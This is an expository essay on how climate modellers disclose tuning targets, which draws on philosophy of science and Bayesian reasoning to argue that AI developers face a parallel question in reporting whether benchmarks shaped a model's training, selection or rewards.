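# Tuning disclosure in climate modelling as a model for reporting AI evaluation scores

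## What tuning is, in climate models and in AI models

Climate modellers tune a model by adjusting its uncertain parameters until its output matches chosen climate observations. Tuning disclosure means publishing a record of which observations they tuned the model to match and which they did not use. Climate scientists have worked on such records for about fifteen years, because a match with observations used in tuning shows that the adjustment worked, while a match with unused observations is a test that the model could have failed.

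Test scores for artificial intelligence (AI) models raise the same difficulty. Companies usually report a new model's scores on standard tests when they release it, and readers take those scores as a measure of what the model can do. Some of the tests may have influenced how the model was made.

### What a climate model computes

A global climate model simulates the movement of air and seawater around the planet and the heat that they carry. It divides the atmosphere and the ocean into a three-dimensional grid of boxes. Each box has its own temperature, wind or current, moisture or salinity, and the program calculates how all of these change over a few minutes, then starts again from the new values. Balaji, Couvreux and colleagues (2022), in *Are general circulation models obsolete?*, write the whole calculation as one equation:

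dx/dt = R(x) + U(x) + P(x) + F

Here x is the state of the system, meaning all the values in all the boxes. R is the fluid motion the grid can resolve, and U is the fluid motion too small for it to resolve. P covers other processes, such as vapour condensing into cloud and sunlight passing through the air. F stands for outside influences like volcanic eruptions and human emissions of carbon dioxide. A typical model now has grid points about 50 km apart or less. Such a grid may have 20 million points, and a simulated century takes about 3 million steps of 17 or 18 minutes each. Each run produces one possible sequence of weather, and the climate is the average over a long run.

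Physicists know the equations behind R well, but U and P are harder to calculate. A typical cumulus cloud is less than a kilometre across, so a model with boxes 50 km wide cannot simulate one directly. It uses a parameterization, an approximate formula that estimates the combined effect of a small process from the values the model has for the whole box. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) gives cloud cover as an example. A simple formula takes the humidity and temperature of the box and returns the fraction of it that cloud fills. A more elaborate parameterization represents all the cumulus clouds in the box as a single plume of warm, moist air rising from the surface.

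Either way, the formula contains parameters, which are numbers that somebody has to set. Theory, small-scale simulation or field measurement may give a starting value and a plausible range, but many parameters describe things that no instrument can observe directly. *ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) argues that even "physical" climate models depend on many relationships that modellers fitted to limited observations, and that there is a growing risk of overfitting these models to the present climate.

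### The fall speed of ice crystals

High clouds consist largely of ice crystals, which slowly sink, and a climate model must specify how fast. *The fall speeds of sub-100 micron ice crystals* (2008) gives two reasons why this speed is hard to calculate from theory: the crystals are almost never spheres, and the air flows differently around crystals of different sizes. It also cites an estimate that a formula for arbitrary shapes comes within about 20% of the true speed. That estimate is for a single crystal, whereas the model uses one average speed for all the crystals in a box many kilometres wide. Hourdin and colleagues note that this average has no observed counterpart.

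The number nevertheless has a large effect on the simulated planet. Crystals that fall faster leave the cloud sooner, and less ice cloud remains. Ice cloud reflects sunlight and traps heat, so with less of it the model absorbs more sunlight and loses more heat. Hourdin and colleagues multiplied the fall speed by a range of factors in four models that share the same fall-speed formula. They plotted the absorbed sunlight and outgoing heat alongside an observed value of about 240 watts per square metre for each, give or take 4. Modellers pick a factor that brings both flows, and the gap between them (the planet's energy balance), close to observations.

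The gap between incoming and outgoing energy has to be very small. The Earth receives about 340 watts per square metre from the sun and returns nearly all of it to space, while the warming ocean takes up roughly 0.5. An error of 1 watt per square metre in this balance typically shifts the surface temperature of a full climate model by 0.5 to 1.5 degrees. Clouds cool the planet by about 20 watts per square metre, but scientists know that figure only to within several watts. The model therefore needs precision where measurements leave modellers the most room to choose.

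*Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery* (Grundner, Beucler and colleagues, 2025) describes the tuning of ICON-A, an atmosphere model with an 80 km grid and a 10-minute time step. Before tuning, the model could reach a reasonable energy balance only by absorbing too much sunlight and emitting too much heat, two errors that roughly cancelled. Its clouds covered too little of the globe, 59.3%. The team lowered the fall-speed coefficient by a tenth, from 2.5 to 2.25, so that ice stayed in the clouds for longer. This change is well inside the 20% margin that theory allows for a single crystal. They also slightly changed two other parameters, one for the mixing of air into rising clouds and one for the humidity at which high cloud forms. Cloud cover rose above 60%, and both energy flows came close to the observed values.

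Other changes could have produced a similar balance. *Tuning the climate of a global model* (2012), a study of the Max Planck Institute's climate model, found considerable ambiguity in the choice of parameters and presented three plausible versions of the model, each tuned differently. The choice can also affect results that people care about more than the energy balance, such as climate sensitivity, the eventual warming that a model gives for a doubling of carbon dioxide. Climate sensitivity depends on some of the parameters that modellers commonly adjust, though the three tunings in the Max Planck study changed it less than the researchers had expected.

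### Where tuning happens

Hourdin and colleagues define tuning as choosing parameter values that minimise the distance between a model's output and selected observations, or reduce it to an acceptable size. The selected observations are called tuning targets. In a 2014 poll of 23 modelling centres, 22 said they adjusted parameters in this way. The most common target was the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere, which 70% of the centres rated decisive, compared with 26% for global surface temperature.

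Modellers tune at three levels, in the order in which they build a model. First they adjust a single process by tuning one parameterization by itself, often in a model reduced to one vertical column of boxes; 44% of the polled centres used such columns. Then they tune a whole component, such as the atmosphere or ocean, while fixing the conditions at its edges. For instance, they run the atmosphere over observed sea temperatures, and 83% of the centres did something of this kind. Finally they connect the components and tune the whole system, because an atmosphere and an ocean that each work well separately may drift when they interact. For this step, 74% of the centres used a simulation of the climate of 1850.

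Much of this work is still manual. *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models* (2026) describes the usual practice as ad hoc and inefficient, with hand tuning giving little information about how strongly the results depend on each parameter. Automatic methods exist, including one by Grundner and colleagues that adjusts 24 parameters. An algorithm runs the model for two simulated days and measures how far the output lies outside the observed ranges (231 to 242 watts per square metre for outgoing heat, 100 to 110 for reflected sunlight, and similar ranges for cloud, rain and water vapour). It then changes the parameters and tries again, and later repeats the procedure with runs of a week, a month and a year. People still choose the targets and decide which parameters the algorithm may change, so automated tuning still needs to be disclosed. Disclosure is easier,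 though, because the targets have to appear in the code.

Modellers also choose how fine the grid should be and which processes to include, often by looking at how realistic the simulated climate is. Hourdin and colleagues count this as tuning "in a wide sense". These choices change no parameter, so a list of parameter values would not reveal them.

In the ICON-A study, Grundner and colleagues replaced the model's cloud formula with an equation found by machine learning, then tuned the old and new versions to the same targets, which makes the comparison between them fair. One target was average cloud cover over a patch of the southeast Pacific. The new version's errors in cloud cover off Chile and Peru were half as large as the old version's, but its closeness to the satellite record there is weaker evidence because the tuning aimed at it. Over the Southern Ocean, the errors shrank by about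 three quarters. That result is stronger evidence for the new equation because the team had set no regional target there, although global cloud cover was a target. Readers can tell the two cases apart only because the paper lists its targets. This is why Hourdin and colleagues call it "essential to know" whether a model used a metric as a target before comparing models on it. Philosophers of science call evidence that played no part in building or choosing a model "use-novel".

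### How developers build and score a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. The calculation uses adjustable numbers called weights, and a leading system has many billions of them. The comparison with climate models is loose here, because a single weight has no physical meaning or plausible range, unlike the fall speed of ice. Developers set the weights through training, which has several stages, and not by hand.

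The first is pretraining. The developer collects an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and the model predicts each next piece of it in turn. If the model gave the actual next piece a probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. An algorithm then changes all the weights slightly to lower the penalty. After trillions of such predictions, the model can continue almost any kind of text and has learned much of what the training text contained.

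Fine-tuning applies much the same procedure to a smaller set of examples that the developer has carefully chosen, such as questions with good answers or problems with worked solutions. It turns a program that continues text into one that responds to requests.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of imitating existing text, and a grader gives each answer a score, called the reward. The grader may be a person, a second model trained to predict people's ratings, or a program that checks whether a sum is right or code runs correctly. Training then changes the weights to make high-reward answers more likely.

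Developers also choose between versions of a model. They save copies during training, try different data mixtures and settings, and compare the results. They do this at every stage, and at the end they release the version they judge best. Climate modellers make a similar choice when they keep one configuration and drop another.

Developers use benchmarks to compare versions of a model and to tell the public about the one they release. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and the score is usually the percentage the model gets right. The score also depends on how the developer words the request, how many attempts the model gets, and whether it may use a calculator or other tools. Readers want to know how the model would do on other tasks of the same kind, and the score is a good guide to that only if the benchmark's tasks are a fair sample of tasks that are new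 to the model.

A cited metric is a benchmark or evaluation score that a developer publishes as evidence about its model. Three kinds of contact can turn it into something like a tuning target.

- Training exposure is contact between the metric's tasks, answers or close copies and the data that the model was trained on, as when a website in the pretraining text had printed the 500 problems with their solutions.
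- Selection exposure is the use of the metric to choose between model versions, settings or results to publish, as when a developer scores twenty versions on the 500 problems and releases the highest.
- Reward exposure is the use of the metric, its grader or a close copy as the reward signal in reinforcement learning, as when the model earns its reward by solving those same problems.

Selection and reward exposure come from decisions, much as tuning targets do, and the people who made those decisions can write them down. A climate modeller who adjusts the fall speed of ice, for example, knows which measurement the adjustment is meant to match. But training exposure can happen without anyone's knowledge, because nobody reads all the text in a web-scale collection, so an AI developer may have to search its own data to find out whether a test was in it.

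Climate modelling and AI already share one test, ClimateBench, which Watson-Parris and colleagues designed to score traditional and machine-learned climate models on equal terms. They reserve all observations after 2015 for scoring. The current generation of traditional models took part in the sixth phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling centres run the same experiments. The historical experiment of that phase ends in 2014, and Watson-Parris and colleagues say that the later observations were unavailable for tuning those models. Developers of machine-learned models could train on last year's data, so the protocol has to forbid training on the reserved observations, and the value of the score depends on developers keeping to that rule.

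Most AI scores come with neither safeguard. If the user of a climate model needs to know whether a metric was a tuning target, does the reader of an AI score need to know how far the benchmark was used to train the model, select it or set its rewards? Could a regulator, a customer or a benchmark publisher require developers to disclose this? The first question is about evidence, and work on tuning by climate scientists and philosophers bears on it directly. The second is harder to settle by analogy, because a company that sells its model has commercial reasons to keep the details of its training private.

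## What a match shows when the target was known

Philosophers of science studied the difference between fitted and independent matches long before climate modellers began to record their tuning. They call it prediction when a theory agrees with evidence that nobody used to build it, and accommodation when its builders shaped it to fit the evidence. Scientists tend to feel that prediction is worth more. Philosophers disagree about whether that is right, and their reasons affect what a reader needs to know about how a model came to match the evidence.

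### Use-novel evidence

Early writers held that a theory predicted a fact, rather than accommodating it, if scientists proposed the theory before anyone knew the fact. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, contrasts this with a later approach, for which he cites the philosophers Elie Zahar and John Worrall. The later approach depends on whether scientists used the fact to construct the theory, regardless of the date. A decades-old satellite record of cloud cover can still be use-novel for a climate model, as long as the modellers did not use it.

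A standard example is the way planets sometimes appear to stop and move backwards across the sky. Astronomers using Ptolemy's Earth-centred theory reproduced this motion by choosing suitable values for the theory's adjustable parts. In Copernicus's Sun-centred theory, the backward motion follows from the basic geometry, because the Earth and the other planets pass one another as they orbit. Most people feel that the backward motion supports Copernicus more than Ptolemy, though both theories can reproduce it.

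The philosophers Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl describe and then criticise Worrall's explanation in *Model-Selection Theory* (2016). In his account, a general theory has free parameters, and scientists use some of their data to set them. Those data support the chosen version over other versions of the same theory, but they don't support the theory itself. Worrall therefore rules out double counting, which means using the same data both to tune a model and to confirm it. In ICON-A, the measured energy flows helped show that 2.25 was a better fall-speed coefficient for ice than 2.5. By Worrall's rule, they give no reason to think that the model's treatment of clouds is right.

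Climate scientists have adopted much the same rule. The 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, states that "the quantities that are tuned cannot be used in model evaluation" (quoted in Steele and Werndl, 2016, *The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science*). According to the same passage, quantities closely related to the tuned ones provide only weak tests.

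Worrall's rule works exactly in a simple case that Steele and Werndl construct. Two formulas compete to give a quantity z from x and y:

z = ax + by + c  
z = dx + ey² + f

Both formulas have three free parameters and allow for no error. Suppose z is 6 when x = 1 and y = 2, 8 when x = 2 and y = 3, and 12 when x = 2 and y = 4. Both formulas can pass through all three measurements, so these data fix the parameters but cannot show which formula is right. A fourth measurement, not used to set the parameters, gives z = 10 when x = 3 and y = 4. The formula without the square gives exactly 10 there, and the formula with the square gives about 11.1.

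Climate models rarely behave like this. Modellers expect some error in every output, so no measurement leaves only one possible setting, and there is no point at which tuning finishes and testing begins.

### Severe tests

According to the philosopher Deborah Mayo, a match supports a claim if the procedure that produced it would probably have given a worse result had the claim been false. Tuning often fails this severity requirement, because a modeller who keeps adjusting a model until it matches would have obtained a match from a poor model too.

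Mayo accepts some reuse of data. For example, a statistician uses the data to calculate a confidence interval, which is a range of plausible values for a parameter. If the form of the model is correct, the method for a 95% interval produces a range containing the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The resulting claim is trustworthy even though the statistician used the data to construct it, because the method seldom goes wrong. Steele and Werndl agree with Mayo that some good procedures double count, but they are less sure that severity separates the good procedures from the bad ones in the way she intends. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober had already raised this doubt.

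### Overfitting

In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), Hitchcock and Sober proposed, more specifically, that the problem with accommodation is the risk of overfitting. Any set of measurements contains a pattern that will recur and accidents that will not. A flexible theory can overfit by matching the accidents as well as the pattern, and it then performs worse on new data than its fit suggests. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is defective only when scientists fail to guard against overfitting.

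Steele and Werndl give an example with six data points. One formula estimates z from x alone, and a larger formula estimates it from x and y. The larger formula fits the six points slightly better, with an average squared error of 84.8 against 86.3. It could not have fitted worse, since it becomes the smaller formula when the weight on y is zero. In cross-validation, a statistician fits each formula to five of the points, uses it to predict the sixth, and repeats this until each point has been predicted. The larger formula then misses by 19.0 on average and the smaller one by 13.8, so most of what the larger formula gained from y was due to chance.

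The Akaike information criterion reaches the same verdict without holding any data back. Its version for small samples is:

score = −ln(L)/n + p/n + p(p + 1)/(n(n − p − 1))

L is the probability that the best-fitting version of the formula gives to the data, n is the number of data points and p is the number of free parameters. Lower scores are better. In the six-point example, the misfit, −ln(L)/n, is almost the same for both formulas, at 3.64 for the larger and 3.65 for the smaller. The remaining terms add 1.50 to the larger formula's score and 0.67 to the smaller one's, so the smaller formula has the better score, 4.31 against 5.14.

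Steele and Werndl interpret these added terms as a penalty for having already used the data in fitting. On average, a formula fits the data that set its parameters slightly better than it fits new data, and the penalty corrects for the expected difference. Double counting is therefore acceptable here, as long as the scientist applies the penalty. The calculation assumes that all the data, including future data, are independent draws from one unchanging source. It also requires the number of free parameters, which a reader can know only if the modeller reports it.

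### How far a match should move a reader

Bayesian reasoning expresses belief as a probability and revises it when evidence arrives. The rule for a match is:

odds after = odds before × P(match if the model is good) / P(match if the model is bad)

No climate model is exactly true, so a "good" model here means one that is adequate for the reader's purpose, such as predicting the change in mean surface temperature over the next fifty years to within half a degree. Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, follow the philosopher Wendy Parker in saying that evidence can support only a model's adequacy for a purpose.

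Suppose a reader starts with a belief of 0.50 that a model is good. A good model matches a certain observation with probability 0.9, and a bad model that nobody tuned to the observation matches it with probability 0.1. A match multiplies the odds that the model is good by nine, so the reader's belief rises from 0.50 to 0.90. Now suppose the modellers tuned the model to the observation, and that tuning lets a bad model match with probability 0.85. A match then multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.85, so the reader's belief rises from 0.50 to 0.51.

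A reader who thinks it equally likely that the modellers tuned or didn't must average the match probabilities for the two cases. A bad model then has a 0.475 probability of matching, and a match raises the reader's belief that the model is good to 0.65.

| What the reader knows | Chance that a good model matches | Chance that a bad model matches | Belief after a match | Belief after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
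| Modellers did not tune to the observation | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Modellers tuned to the observation | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Nothing about tuning | 0.90 | 0.475 | 0.65 | 0.16 |

The figure of 0.65 is lower than the midpoint between 0.90 and 0.51 because a match is itself a sign of tuning. Matches are more common among tuned models, so a match raises the reader's estimate of the probability of tuning from 0.50 to 0.64.

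When modellers don't say whether they tuned to the target, a reader's belief after an untuned match is 0.65 instead of 0.90, and belief after a tuned match is 0.14 higher than it should be. Modellers have a reason to disclose an untuned match and to keep quiet about a tuned one. Readers who understand this will be more suspicious of silence. A reader who thinks that nine in ten silent modellers tuned will raise their belief only to 0.54. Climate scientists have argued publicly over this sort of uncertainty in the case of twentieth-century warming, for example on the blog RealClimate (2016).

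False disclosure does more damage than silence, because it moves a reader from 0.51 to 0.90. *State of the field*, a survey of the debate over novel prediction, cites the philosopher Michael Gardner's view that lying about having predicted a result is a dishonesty close to fabricating data. The survey notes that this reaction makes sense only if fitting a theory to a known result gives it less support than predicting the result. If a tuned match gave as much support as an untuned one, the lie would not mislead anyone about the theory.

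### The case for counting tuned data

In their 2013 paper, Steele and Werndl argue that the ban on double counting is wrong as a general rule. They distinguish a base model, a set of equations with free parameters, from its instances, the versions with every parameter fixed. Tuning finds which instances of a base model the data favour. Even Worrall accepts that this confirms one instance over another. The dispute is over whether the same data can also favour one base model over another.

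They can, according to the Bayesian rule for a base model. The probability that a base model gives to the data is the average over its instances, with each instance weighted by how plausible it was before the data arrived:

P(data given A) = P(data given A₁) × P(A₁ given A) + P(data given A₂) × P(A₂ given A) + …

Suppose two types of model, A and B, each have ten possible settings, all equally plausible beforehand, and each setting either reproduces the data or does not. Type A reproduces them at one setting and type B at five. After tuning, both types match the data perfectly, so a reader who saw only the tuned models would judge them equally well supported. But averaged over all ten settings, the probability of reproducing the data is 1/10 for type A and 5/10 for type B, so the data favour type B by five to one. If the two types were equally probable beforehand, the probability of type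 B rises to 0.83. The same calculation finds the working settings and compares the types, so the modeller uses the data only once.

A base model can also gain support because the settings that fit the data were more plausible beforehand. Steele and Werndl illustrate this with two studies by Reto Knutti and colleagues, who used temperature records to estimate how strongly aerosols, small airborne particles, cool the climate. Before looking at the records, the researchers thought a value near −1 watt per square metre most likely. Both base models fitted the records with values between about −1.5 and 0.2, so the data favoured neither. If one of them had needed values between −2.7 and −1, the same data would have counted against it, because those values were less plausible.

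Worrall replies that scientists in such cases need only some of the data to set the parameters, and that the rest can confirm the model. Steele and Werndl answer that splitting the data this way throws away information about the parameters, and that Bayesian reasoning uses all the data both to set the parameters and to confirm the model.

The argument can also be made without Bayesian methods. Steele and Werndl discuss a study of surface humidity from 1973 to 2003 by Katharine Willett and colleagues, who estimated from the data how strongly humidity had responded to human and to natural influences. The best estimates were 1.12 for the human influence and 2.22 for the natural one, and neither 95% interval included zero. Willett and colleagues concluded that a model with natural influences alone could not explain the record. They used the same data to set the parameters and, with an ordinary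 statistical test, to reject the natural-only model. Steele and Werndl expect that cross-validation would probably lead to the same conclusion, because the data are plentiful and the natural-only model fits them badly whatever its parameter values.

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz identified a limit to this defence. If a theory can fit every possible set of data equally well, fitting the actual data does not support it. Type A would be such a theory if there were ten possible observations and each of its ten settings produced a different one. It would have matched whatever happened, so its match would count for no more than a random guess.

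Steele and Werndl also accept a version of the complaint about double counting. A detective who finds an expensive earring at a murder scene and concludes that a rich guest is the most likely killer cannot then cite the earring as a further reason to suspect the guest. In the ten-setting example, a reader who counted the same data twice would multiply the odds by 25 instead of 5 and reach a belief of 0.96 instead of 0.83. They note that scientists can do this without noticing, because the evidence may already have determined which models they thought worth considering. They recommend counting the evidence only once. A reader of someone else's model can do that only by knowing where the evidence has already been used, so disclosure is still needed even if one accepts Steele and Werndl's defence of tuned data.

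### Frisch's reply

In a talk abstract, *Model Tuning and Predictivism* (2014), the philosopher Mathias Frisch rejects both the climate scientists' view that tuned evidence cannot be used to evaluate a model and Steele and Werndl's view that tuning is simply hypothesis testing. Using climate tuning as one of his cases, he defends a weak predictivism, the view that successful prediction sometimes supports a model more strongly than accommodating known data does.

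*A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning* (2014) argues that successful prediction can be evidence of "good-making" features that are hard to detect in any other way. Faults can be just as hard to detect. Before ICON-A's final tuning, for example, two errors in its energy balance cancelled each other. A model whose errors happen to cancel in one quantity is unlikely to get an unrelated quantity right as well, so a match that nobody tuned the model to produce is evidence that it does not depend on such luck.

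Steele and Werndl's calculation is correct if someone can supply a list of the possible settings, how plausible each was beforehand and how well each one fits. Nobody can do this for a full climate model. Trying just ten values of each of the 24 parameters that Grundner and colleagues tuned, in every combination, would take 10²⁴ runs. Readers usually see one tuned model and have to guess at the rest, which is where Frisch's hidden features matter most. His position is also compatible with much of Steele and Werndl's. In the table above, a tuned match does raise belief, from 0.50 to 0.51, but an untuned match raises it far more.

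### The target and the search

Tuning can weaken the evidence from a match by very different amounts. If it raises a bad model's chance of matching from 0.1 to only 0.2, a match still raises belief that the model is good to 0.82. If it raises the chance to 0.5, belief reaches 0.64, and at 0.85 it reaches 0.51. A list of tuning targets does not distinguish between these cases, so the reader also needs to know how much searching the match took.

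A rough calculation shows how quickly trying more settings weakens the evidence from a match. Suppose that a bad model has a 0.1 chance of matching at any one setting, and that the settings are independent. The chance of at least one match is 0.41 after five tries and 0.85, the figure in the table, after eighteen. Eighteen tries would also help a good model, which would match almost every time, but accounting for this raises the reader's belief that the model is good only from 0.51 to 0.54. Real settings are not independent, so a modeller may need more tries to find a match, or fewer if experience suggests where to look.

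The settings that failed are part of the evidence too. In the ten-setting example, type B's whole advantage is the number of settings that work, and a paper that gives only the final parameter values omits that number. Manual tuning makes the number hard to recover. Jebeile, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning and the quest for objectivity in climate model parameterization*, describe how modellers use judgement to pick the targets, the plausible parameter ranges and the measure of success. They may have to choose, for instance, between improving ocean heat transport in the North Atlantic and improving tropical convection. An automated search at least produces a log of its runs.

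The plausibility of the final setting also matters. Steele and Werndl distinguish ad hoc tuning, in which modellers add or adjust something to compensate for a fault elsewhere in the model, from more modest tuning that leaves a model no less plausible than its rivals. Ad hoc tuning improves the fit but makes the model less believable. Theory gives a rough range for the fall speed of ice, so a reader can judge whether the tuned value is plausible if the modellers report how far they moved it.

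### Models with billions of parameters

The same calculation of how much a match should raise our belief that a model is good applies to language models, because it depends only on how likely a bad model is to match. Here a benchmark score takes the place of the observation, and a good model is one that would do about as well on new tasks of the same kind.

The penalty for reused data does not carry over so easily. The last term of the Akaike formula divides by n − p − 1, which reaches zero when the number of parameters is one less than the number of data points. A model with billions of weights trained on a benchmark of 500 problems would be far beyond that point, and the formula would give no meaningful correction. Counting weights is a poor guide in any case, because very large models can fit noisy training data exactly and still do well on new data, which researchers call benign overfitting.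 *What is overfitting?* (2021), the abstract of a philosophy talk, distinguishes two concepts of overfitting. One is a large gap between errors on training data and errors on new data, and the other is that a simpler model would generalise better. Benign overfitting is puzzling only to people who expect the simpler model to generalise better.

The abstract also argues that an overfitted model is worse than a rival only when all other evidence supports the two equally, and that no general method can establish such equal support for machine-learned models. A reader of a benchmark score therefore can't use the model's size to decide how much to discount the score, and needs results on tasks that the developer did not use.

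Steele and Werndl's defence of tuned data is also harder to apply to language models, because it relies on knowing beforehand which settings are plausible, and a single weight has no plausible range. Schurz's limit, however, is easily reached. A developer who trained a large model on 500 problems and their answers could probably have taught it a wrong answer key just as easily, so a high score on those problems would show very little about its skill. Training on different problems of the same kind is different, because that is how a model acquires the skill. If the developer used the benchmark only to choose between finished versions, the number of versions matters more than the number of weights.

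Use-novel tasks have a clearer role here than in Worrall's debate, because most customers want to know how a particular system will perform on their own work rather than whether a general theory is true. A test on unused tasks can estimate that performance only if the customer's work resembles the test. Steele and Werndl raise the same worry about climate, where some scientists doubt that past records are a good guide to a much warmer future. They point out that setting aside part of the record does not resolve this doubt.

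Frisch's argument about hidden features probably applies more strongly to language models than to the climate models he had in mind. Nobody can check a language model's weights against nature, so a reader who does not know how the developer used a benchmark has little other basis for interpreting the score.

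## The disputed target: twentieth-century warming

A modelling team can tell readers how it used an observation only if it knows, and for twentieth-century warming that is often unclear. According to the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL), a United States government laboratory in Princeton, the last two decades of the century were 0.52 to 0.56 degrees warmer than 1881–1920. Every modeller knew about this warming before starting work, and that knowledge can shape a model in many ways even without deliberate tuning. Yet people sometimes treat a model's ability to reproduce the warming as a mark of its quality.

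### Two models with the same past

Greenhouse gases and other outside influences change the planet's energy balance. The size of that change, in watts per square metre, is the forcing, F. As the surface warms by ΔT degrees, the planet sends more heat to space, which offsets part of the forcing. The feedback parameter, λ, is the change in the energy balance for each degree of warming, and it is negative because a warmer planet loses more energy. What remains of the forcing, F + λΔT, goes almost entirely into the ocean. The ocean takes up heat at a rate roughly proportional to the warming, κΔT, where κ measures how readily it does so. Setting the two amounts equal and solving for the warming gives:

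ΔT ≈ F/(κ − λ)

Much of the difference in λ between models comes from clouds. If a model's low clouds thin as the surface warms, they let in more sunlight, which moves λ closer to zero and raises the model's climate sensitivity. The table compares two invented models with the same κ. Temperatures are in kelvins (K), which are the same size as degrees Celsius.

| | High-sensitivity model | Low-sensitivity model |
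|---|---|---|
| Forcing so far, F | 1.36 | 2.04 |
| Ocean heat uptake, κ | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Feedback parameter, λ | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| Warming so far | 1.36/1.6 = 0.85 K | 2.04/2.4 = 0.85 K |
| Warming when forcing reaches 4 | 4/1.6 = 2.5 K | 4/2.4 = 1.7 K |
| Eventual warming if forcing stays at 4 | 4/0.8 = 5.0 K | 4/1.6 = 2.5 K |

Both models reproduce the same past warming, but their projections of future warming differ by 0.8 K. Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of roughly 4 watts per square metre, so the bottom row gives the models' climate sensitivities. κ does not appear in that row because the ocean eventually stops taking up heat.

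The two models can have different forcings for the same history because of aerosols, which reflect sunlight and brighten clouds. Suppose greenhouse gases have added 2.6 watts per square metre in both. The high-sensitivity model then needs 1.24 watts per square metre of aerosol cooling to reach its total forcing, and the low-sensitivity model needs 0.56. Scientists have trouble ruling out either value, partly because nobody measured how many particles were in the air before industry began. The models disagree about future warming because aerosol cooling has roughly levelled off since the 1970s while carbon dioxide has kept rising. As governments clean up the air, aerosols offset less of the warming that a high-sensitivity model produces.

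Kiehl (2007), in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, found this kind of offset across a wide range of real models. Their total human forcing differed by a factor of two, and those with stronger forcing tended to have lower sensitivity. Much of the difference came from aerosol forcing, which varied threefold. Crook and Forster (2011), in *A balance between radiative forcing and climate feedback*, likewise found that models generally reproduced twentieth-century temperatures well but for different reasons. They concluded that giving more weight to the models that best matched the past could not narrow the range of future warming.

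Some scientists suspected that modellers had been choosing aerosol treatments to suit their models' sensitivity, perhaps without noticing. Later results weakened that suspicion. *Practice and philosophy of climate model tuning across six U.S. modeling centers* (Schmidt, Bader and colleagues, 2017) reports a correlation between aerosol forcing and sensitivity of 0.24 for the third phase of CMIP and 0.19 for the fifth, CMIP5. Schmidt and his co-authors consider both correlations too low to show that modellers in general tuned one against the other.

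Even a strong correlation would not show that modellers had adjusted parameters to match the warming record. The equation implies that among models that match past warming, those with higher sensitivity must have weaker forcing, unless the ocean makes up the difference. A scientist who built a hundred models at random and kept the ones that matched would see the same pattern without adjusting any parameters, but would still have used the warming record to choose which models to keep.

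### Three versions of one model

The climate model CM3 was GFDL's first attempt to include the effect of aerosols on clouds. Extra particles spread a cloud's water over more and smaller drops, which makes the cloud brighter and slower to rain. The CMIP5 version of CM3 warmed by 0.32 K by the end of the twentieth century, well below the observed warming. Its predecessor, CM2, left out the effect on clouds and warmed by 0.66 K.

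After the CMIP5 version of the model was finalised, Golaz, Horowitz and Levy (2013) built two alternatives, described in *Cloud tuning in a coupled climate model*. They changed the threshold at which cloud drops begin to merge into rain, then adjusted other cloud settings to restore the energy balance. The climate of 1981–2000 was almost indistinguishable in all three versions, but the cooling from aerosols acting on clouds differed by up to 1.2 watts per square metre, so the versions warmed by very different amounts over the century. If κ − λ is 2, that difference in forcing changes past warming by 0.6 K, about as much as the whole observed warming.

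The warmest version agreed best with the temperature record, but it needed rain to begin at a smaller drop size than scientists have measured in real clouds. Held (2016), a GFDL climate scientist writing on his blog, describes this as a familiar tension in an imperfect model, where improving the match to one set of observations worsens the match to another. He would give past warming a lot of weight, and prefers to study models that offer a workable explanation of it, even if they match other observations somewhat less well. Another modeller could reasonably give more weight to the cloud measurements.

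If a laboratory had built only the warmest version and reported the energy balance as its tuning target, the statement would be true. But a reader could not tell from the simulated present-day climate whether anyone had picked the drop size with the warming record in mind, because the other two versions simulate nearly the same one.

### A laboratory that tuned to the record openly

*Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model to Improve the Match* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020) describes how a team at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg finished correcting several programming errors in its atmosphere code in 2013, including some that affected how the model conserved energy. The institute's previous model had a climate sensitivity of 3.5 K and already warmed more than the real planet had. The corrected version had a sensitivity of about 7 K, because its low tropical clouds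 broke up rapidly as the surface warmed.

The team did not want to put the errors back, and it had no plans at the time to add more aerosol cooling, which could have masked the extra warming. Instead, it decided to tune the model explicitly to match past warming by lowering the sensitivity to about 3 K. The team discussed rejecting any version with a sensitivity above 4 K. Mauritsen and Roeckner suppose that they would also have rejected one below 2 K, though the question never came up.

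Measuring sensitivity properly takes a 150-year run in which modellers suddenly quadruple the carbon dioxide. Before that they must bring the ocean and atmosphere into balance, which takes weeks or months of computing. The team used a shortcut. It ran the atmosphere alone for ten years over observed sea temperatures and again over seas 4 K warmer, then divided the change in the energy balance by the warming to get λ. It scaled the known sensitivity of the old model accordingly:

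new sensitivity ≈ 3.5 K × (old λ / new λ)

The new λ was about half the old one, which gives a sensitivity of roughly 7 K. Both runs could finish overnight, so the team could check the sensitivity of each new version during development.

The most effective change was to make air rising in shallow clouds mix faster with the air around it. The team raised this mixing rate tenfold in its first tests, which spread low cloud through a deeper layer, so warming removed less of it. Other changes pushed the sensitivity back up to nearly 5 K, and a full 150-year run gave 4.8 K. The team traced the rise to particular parameters and altered them, but this left the model with sea ice that was too thin and too little rain over tropical land. The team reached a satisfactory compromise by also letting more low cloud form beneath layers of warm air. The finished model had a sensitivity of about 2.8 K.

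Changing the mixing rate did not make the model worse in other respects, but adjusting two other settings to lower sensitivity did. These were the humidity at which cloud begins to form and the amount of ice needed before crystals grow as droplets evaporate. Modellers who had ignored past warming might well have set these two differently.

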